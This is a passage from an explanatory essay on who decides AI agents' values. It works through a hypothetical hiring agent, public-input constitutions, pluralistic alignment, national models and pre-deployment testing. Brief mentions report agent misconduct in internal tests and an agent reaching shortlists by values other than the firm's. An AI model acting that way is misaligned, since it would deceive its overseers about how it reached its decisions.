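Much of this debate about who should decide agents' values took place inside one of the companies that currently decide them. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, as Gabriel did, and Prabhakaran worked at Google. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Mohamed and colleagues are quite critical of the industry.

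### The user's or deployer's choice, within limits

The position closest to how companies sell AI is that customers should choose which values their agents follow, within limits. In their chapter on value alignment in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and Keeling (2024) quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting "broad bounds set by society" and then user choice. They connect this to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Letting users choose respects their autonomy and avoids a lot of conflict. For example, a devout user and a secular one can get different advice about marriage from the same model without having to settle their disagreement.

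The position works best when the person who gives the instructions also lives with the results, but in hiring these are different people. Gabriel and Keeling therefore describe alignment as a relationship between four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for example by helping users dominate other people or by manipulating users for the developer's benefit. It can also fail by restricting users too much for a collective goal such as national security.

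In this scheme the Kenyan applicant is just part of society, like everyone else who isn't using the agent. Stronger duties to users wouldn't help the applicant. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers, much like trustees, owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour to the users who rely on their assistants. If the recruiting agent owed these duties only to the firm, the applicants could end up worse off.

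A more promising reply is to build duties to other people into the agent's job. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and Franklin argue that AI systems should meet standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A human recruiter works for the employer but is expected to read applications honestly and tell candidates the truth about the job. An agent in the same role could have the same duties. Someone would still have to organise the negotiation, so this reply relies on a fair procedure.

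### An instruction to follow a local custom

Suppose the firm's local manager adds a line to the recruiting agent's system prompt telling it to follow local custom for jobs with overnight travel and invite a woman to interview only after her husband or father has agreed. The custom is invented for this example, and it conflicts with Article 27 of Kenya's constitution, which gives women and men a right to equal opportunities. But the manager may sincerely believe that families expect to be asked.

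| Position | What the agent should do | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | Refuse to apply the rule | How the rights apply to private employers |
| Local standards | Refuse if the standard is Kenyan law, comply if it is the manager's account of custom | Who speaks for the place |
| Fair procedure | Refuse, unless the women affected could accept the rule | Who took part, and on what terms |
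| Decolonial and relational critiques | Leave the decision to the people affected, including the women | What they decide |
| Deployer's choice | Comply within the limits | Whether the limits count a lost interview as harm |

The first and third positions give the same answer here but would disagree in a different case. If a community debated the custom openly, women voted on equal terms, and most of them wanted to keep it, a defender of human rights would still refuse to apply it to the women who had voted against it. Someone who cared only about procedure would have to accept the result or admit that some protections come before any vote. Gabriel allows for the second option, since he warns that whole societies can be badly wrong about morality and that AI should not be tied too closely to current opinion.

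The custom makes only women ask permission, so relational ethics may not favour it, even though it brings the family into the decision. An ethic of mutual recognition would fit better with couples consulting each other, or with the employer considering how overnight travel affects any family.

The deployer's position depends on what harm means. Gabriel and Keeling explain Mill's idea of harm as injury to people, or a setback to important interests "in which they have rights". Losing an interview is clearly a setback, but it is a harm in this sense only if the woman has a right to be considered on equal terms. The human rights position was supposed to establish whether she does, so respect for the firm's choice can't settle the case alone.

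The custom would also work differently if an agent applied it. One manager may ask for a husband's consent and another may not, so a woman whom one firm turns away can try another. Schuster and Kilov point out that AI makes such treatment systematic. If many employers used the same model with the same rule, she would face it at all of them. People may also judge the agent more harshly or more leniently than the manager. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, discuss evidence that people don't always apply the same moral standards to humans and AI systems. A community that accepts a custom among its members therefore might not accept a machine enforcing it.

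The manager may also be wrong about the custom, and models easily accept false claims of this kind, as they did about Indonesian presents. One manager's word is weak evidence of what millions of people expect, so an agent that defers to local standards needs some way to check claims about them.

A sensible agent could tell the manager that it won't contact husbands and fathers, and suggest describing the travel to every applicant and asking whether they can do it. This would meet any legitimate purpose behind the rule. If a woman then wrote that she wanted to talk it over with her husband first, the agent should give her time to do so. This is consistent with all five positions, because she would be the one choosing to involve him.

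### Three kinds of unfairness

When people say that an AI agent is unfair to their country, they may mean that it serves them badly, that it is wrong about what they are like, or that it judges them by standards they had no part in choosing. These complaints often occur together, but each needs a different remedy.

Unequal service is the easiest to recognise. If the recruiting agent misreads Kenyan school grades more often than German ones, Kenyan applicants get worse service, even if everyone agrees on what good grades are worth. Plum and colleagues cite NormAD, a set of about 2,600 stories about social norms in 75 countries. Even when given the relevant norm, the best model tested judged about 82% of cases correctly, compared with about 95% for people. All the models tested are now old. Better data and testing could fix much of this unequal service without agreement about values.

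Misrepresentation means giving a false or narrow picture of a group. A model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use may answer only "chopsticks", although many also use spoons and forks. Plum and colleagues also describe a study in which models writing in Arabic put Western names and references into Arab settings. A recruiting agent that assumes Kenyan applicants will defer to their managers also misrepresents a group. Fixing this takes both more accurate knowledge and a habit of treating information about a group as a weak guide to any one of its members.

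Imposed norms would remain a problem even if the agent made no factual mistakes. It could read every grade correctly, rely on no false claims about Kenyans, and still mark down the applicant who nursed a parent because its developer's training rewarded uninterrupted careers. More data about Kenya wouldn't solve this problem. The applicant could reasonably ask who decided that caring for a parent counts against people, and whether anyone in Kenya had a chance to disagree.

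Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a developer learns from an accurate survey that 70% of people in a country think mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that reports this figure represents the country better than one that treats everybody there as if they thought like Americans. But if the recruiting agent uses the figure to rank applicants, it imposes the majority's view on every mother who applied, including those in the other 30%. Using one standard for everyone would avoid that, but it could bring back unequal service if the standard was designed for applicants with German certificates and careers. To serve people in a country well, the agent needs information about what they tend to believe, but it also has to recognize when that information should not influence its decision.

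## Ways to make agents represent more people, and how well they work

An applicant who is denied an interview because they spent two years caring for a parent may want to know who chose that standard and how to object to it. Several projects try to give more people a say by asking the public for principles, collecting ratings in more countries, building national models, or testing models before anyone uses them. Their success depends on whether they change what an agent does and whether the people affected gain any power over it.

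### Principles from the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on principles proposed by members of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 1,002 participants resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, although the researchers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and requests that training couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

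Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the product of the estimated shares of each group that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one accept a statement, about 77% of all participants accept it, but it scores only 0.38. If 88% of each group accept a statement, it scores 0.77. The cut-off is about 0.72, so only the second statement gets into the constitution.

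This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule. But a minority gets no such protection if its votes aren't distinctive enough to form a separate group. The score also filters out principles on which the groups disagree, which matter most when societies have different values. Where the remaining principles conflicted, the researchers left the model to balance them.

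The public's constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using for Claude, but put more emphasis on objectivity and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine social categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other refused to answer.

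On opinion-poll questions, however, the public's model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. People may want a model that stays out of political arguments, so following the public's principles and sharing the public's opinions are different goals.

The experiment showed that public input can change a model's answers, but it didn't test agents. The participants had no way to make Anthropic use the result, though the company chose to add a principle on disability rights from the project to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

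### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI later surveyed a more international group of about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, including Kenya, India, Mexico and Japan (*Collective alignment*, 2025). About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

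People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two answers in the same order, random rankings would agree with people half the time, so the result is respectable but not overwhelming. The model had also been trained on human preferences, which may have affected how it interpreted the rules. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

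OpenAI's staff then decided which changes to make. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to chatbots, OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It rejected participants' wish for more political content tailored to particular people, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. OpenAI's argument on political content is reasonable, since someone ranking a single answer can't see the danger of mass manipulation, but it also means the company decides when the public's judgment counts. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final changes matched what they had meant.

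The same survey produced a dataset that shows how summarising people's views removes their disagreements. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated and wrote criteria for good answers to each prompt. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The full list of criteria includes both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The shortened list, which keeps up to four compatible criteria, drops both. The criteria it keeps are to warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, describe the advantages of including women, and avoid encouraging men-only advertisements.

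Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, while the scores matched the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. The scores therefore predict a crowd's preferences better than an individual's, which limits their use for people with minority views.

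### Agents that speak for people, and talks with religious groups

Consulting people on every new question would take a lot of their time. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. In the study, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in the discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

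Participants' average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 7.6 when they took part directly, 6.9 when they had an agent and 6.1 with the single model. On that scale, having an agent closed a little over half the gap between the single model and taking part directly. Anthis and colleagues report that it closed 68% of the gap, which matches their separate satisfaction questionnaire. Participants rated the agents' discussion about as fair as the one they had joined themselves.

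In another experiment, however, with 5,947 discussions on behalf of simulated people, the simulated people got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents built on the other four models tested, and agents built on Mistral Large had the least. In an international consultation, people with access only to a less persuasive model could therefore lose influence without knowing why. No company or government had to follow the budgets that the study produced.

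Anthropic has recently used conversations instead of votes. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One meeting led to an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a tool it could use during tasks to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions. Building the tool into Claude's decision process markedly reduced misconduct in several internal tests, though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the reduction came from the reminder and how much from the pause.

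That is better evidence of a change in an agent's conduct than any of the surveys provide. But the reminder was of commitments Claude already had, so it didn't add anyone else's values. Anthropic hopes the talks will inform Claude's constitution, but the groups have no vote on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, objects to this kind of arrangement, arguing that Anthropic decides the values of a model used in dozens of countries and that such a thorough document can make open questions look settled. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, however, points out that the public can read and debate written principles much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. Publishing the principles helps critics identify what they object to, but the company can still ignore them.

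### Pluralism when an agent has to act

Some researchers want models to represent disagreement rather than settle it, a goal called pluralistic alignment. In 2024 Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions. Overton pluralism means presenting a range of reasonable answers, steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a chosen outlook, and distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. A chatbot can do any of these when someone asks how employers should treat time spent caring for a parent, but they work differently in an agent that chooses which job applicants to interview.

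| Version | What a chatbot can do | What happens if the recruiting agent does it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explain several views of the career gap | It still has to interview the applicant or not |
| Steerable | Answer from the outlook the user requests | It applies the outlook that the firm requests |
| Distributional | Give each view as often as people hold it | It treats identical applicants differently |

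Suppose 70% of people think the agent should credit the gap and 30% disagree. If the agent credited it at random in 70% of cases, its decision would match the view of a randomly chosen person 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always credited the gap, it would match 70% of the time. Copying the population's split of views would therefore satisfy fewer people on average, and could give two applicants with the same CV different results by chance.

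Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, similarly accept that combining people's preferences can be useful when a system has to choose an action. An agent could still use information about disagreement. It could pass a case to a person when the relevant public is closely divided, or describe the competing views in its note to the recruiter. Both options reduce the speed that the firm bought the agent for.

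Steering suits an agent best because it produces one consistent policy. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which compares models on organisational decisions, also treats such decisions mainly as cases for steering. In one area it examined, models were about equally accurate in their final decisions, even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process followed the organisation's policy. A firm could therefore approve a hiring shortlist without noticing that the agent had used values other than the firm's to reach it. Steering also gives control to whoever writes the instructions, which in hiring is the employer.

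A model can match a country's overall opinions and still be seriously wrong about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reversed those figures, for instance by swapping the views of women and men, would still predict the correct national figure of 50%.

Research on presenting a range of views is less advanced for particular countries than in general. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work published up to October 2026 and found seven papers on steering models to the outlook of a country or region and ten on matching its spread of answers, but none that met their criteria for testing whether a model covers the range of views within a country or region. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the general problem by training a single small model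 to present several views. An earlier system needed a set of models for different communities and another to summarise their output. Using one model could make the method cheaper, but the method improves explanations more than decisions.

### Preference data from more countries

PRISM showed that people disagree about what they want from models, but a rater can choose only from the answers on offer. If the prompt is "I'm struggling with a loss", one rater may prefer an answer that draws on their faith and another a secular one. If the model offers four secular answers, the ratings won't reveal this difference, however many countries the raters come from.

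*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, including some written to express opposite ends of the two value scales on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Preferences varied a lot within all five countries. But in English, all 21 models tested gave answers that were almost entirely secular and in favour of self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

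The models could produce other answers when asked. When researchers collected four answers the usual way, by sampling a model repeatedly, at least one of the four was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking one model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. For survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, the figure rose from 30% to 53%.

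The variety of the answers also affected training. Zhang and colleagues tried four common ways of adapting a model to preferences, including DPO and instructions in the prompt. All four were poor at moving models towards the chosen values with PRISM's original answers, but much better with the more varied ones. This is good evidence that better data can change what models write, and that a shortage of foreign raters isn't the only problem.

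The team then used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. Other developers can train on it without paying for a new survey, but it doesn't cover China or any African country. Diverse data doesn't prevent the pooling problem, because a developer can still train one model on everyone's ratings and end up with the majority's favourite answer. The experiments tested chat responses, not whether an agent trained on such data would rank applicants differently. Raters give their preferences once and have no control over how developers use them afterwards.

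### National and regional models

A country can instead pay for its own model, which moves some decisions to institutions that its citizens can more easily influence. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus. The model is unusually open, because its developers published its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. About 40% of that data is in languages other than English. The developers also wrote a Swiss AI Charter to guide the model's answers to contested questions.

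This openness lets outsiders check what Apertus learned from, which they can't do with GPT or Claude. If it repeated a government's wording, a researcher could search the training text for the source. But most Swiss residents couldn't do such a search themselves, and being able to inspect a model doesn't give people a say in how it behaves.

Many national projects also depend on foreign models. Latam-GPT, which Chile's national AI centre coordinates with institutions across Latin America, is built on Meta's Llama. The Indian company Sarvam AI has trained some models from scratch but built Sarvam-M on a model from France's Mistral. In Abu Dhabi, one institute trained the Falcon models itself, while a university built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. Starting from an existing model saves a lot of money, but Uganda's Sunflower and Singapore's Qwen-based model show that the new model can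 inherit political positions from the original.

There is little evidence that locally built models match local values better. Mistral's models weren't consistently closer than American or Chinese models to the views of European survey respondents. Models from Arab countries judged political figures differently from other models, but the study that found this didn't measure whether people in those countries agreed with those judgments.

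A local model may also be worse at the job. In WorldBench's office tasks, EuroLLM-9B, a small model made for European languages, did far worse in those languages than GPT-5. It did about as well as a similarly small model from Alibaba, so its small size is probably the main reason for the gap. Larger models cost more, so governments with small budgets may have to choose between a capable foreign model and a weaker one of their own.

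National control helps citizens only if they have some control over the government or institution in charge. A Kenyan model would not help the applicants in this example unless the German firm chose to use it.

### Disclosure and testing before use

Governments can also regulate the purchase and use of models they didn't build. The ASPI article on decision models proposes three measures for Australia and its democratic partners. IANS reports that Balafoutis, Colville and Shih want companies to disclose which models their products are built on and to test them for Chinese political bias. They also want governments to encourage the use of Western base models.

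Suppliers can easily disclose which model they built on, since they normally know. This would have helped buyers of the Japanese model built on Qwen, who could have assumed it had no connection with China. But buyers can't tell how a product behaves just from knowing its base model, since even decision models built on the same version of Qwen treated requests about China quite differently.

Testing gives better information but costs more. Suppose the recruiting agent passes 50% of ordinary applications at one stage and 45% of equally good ones with a career gap. A test would need about 1,560 independent applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using pairs of applications that differ only in the gap could reduce this number. The firm would also have to test the whole agent, including its system prompt and harness, and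 repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. A large software company may be able to afford this, but a small employer may struggle to, so suppliers would probably have to do much of the testing.

Who writes the test also matters. A model that repeated another government's claims could pass a test only for Chinese political bias, and the test wouldn't measure how the model treated people who had cared for a parent. Supporters of such a test could reply that closer scrutiny is justified because Chinese law imposes political duties on developers that democracies don't. That is a good reason to include questions about China, but it doesn't justify leaving out everything else. Using the same broad test for every supplier would also make it easier to answer the charge that the test is a trade barrier.

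Encouraging Western base models is harder to justify on these grounds. It would exclude Chinese models that performed well and could favour American ones that performed badly. Many developers in places such as Kenya choose Chinese models because they are cheaper to run, and their costs would rise if they had to use Western models to sell their products abroad.

*Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* describes another proposal, SAIA, which would regularly ask models questions from the World Values Survey in a standard way so that regulators can compare the answers with those of their own citizens. It isn't yet fully operational. Regular testing could reveal changes between versions of a model, but questionnaire answers are an unreliable guide to what agents do. Regulators would also have to decide whether a closer match to public opinion is always better, since a hiring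 agent shouldn't apply the majority's view of working mothers to every applicant.

Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that American rules on the contents of documents such as Claude's constitution would run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Testing how a hiring agent treats applicants is probably easier to defend legally, because employment law already restricts discrimination, whatever the employer or its software supplier believes.

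These proposals mainly give information to buyers and regulators, so applicants benefit only if one of them acts on it. To give applicants more influence, the German firm could ask Kenyan job seekers and employment lawyers which details the test should vary, publish the results, and let rejected applicants ask for a review by a person. Someone who had nursed a parent would benefit most from the review, if the reviewer could overrule the agent.
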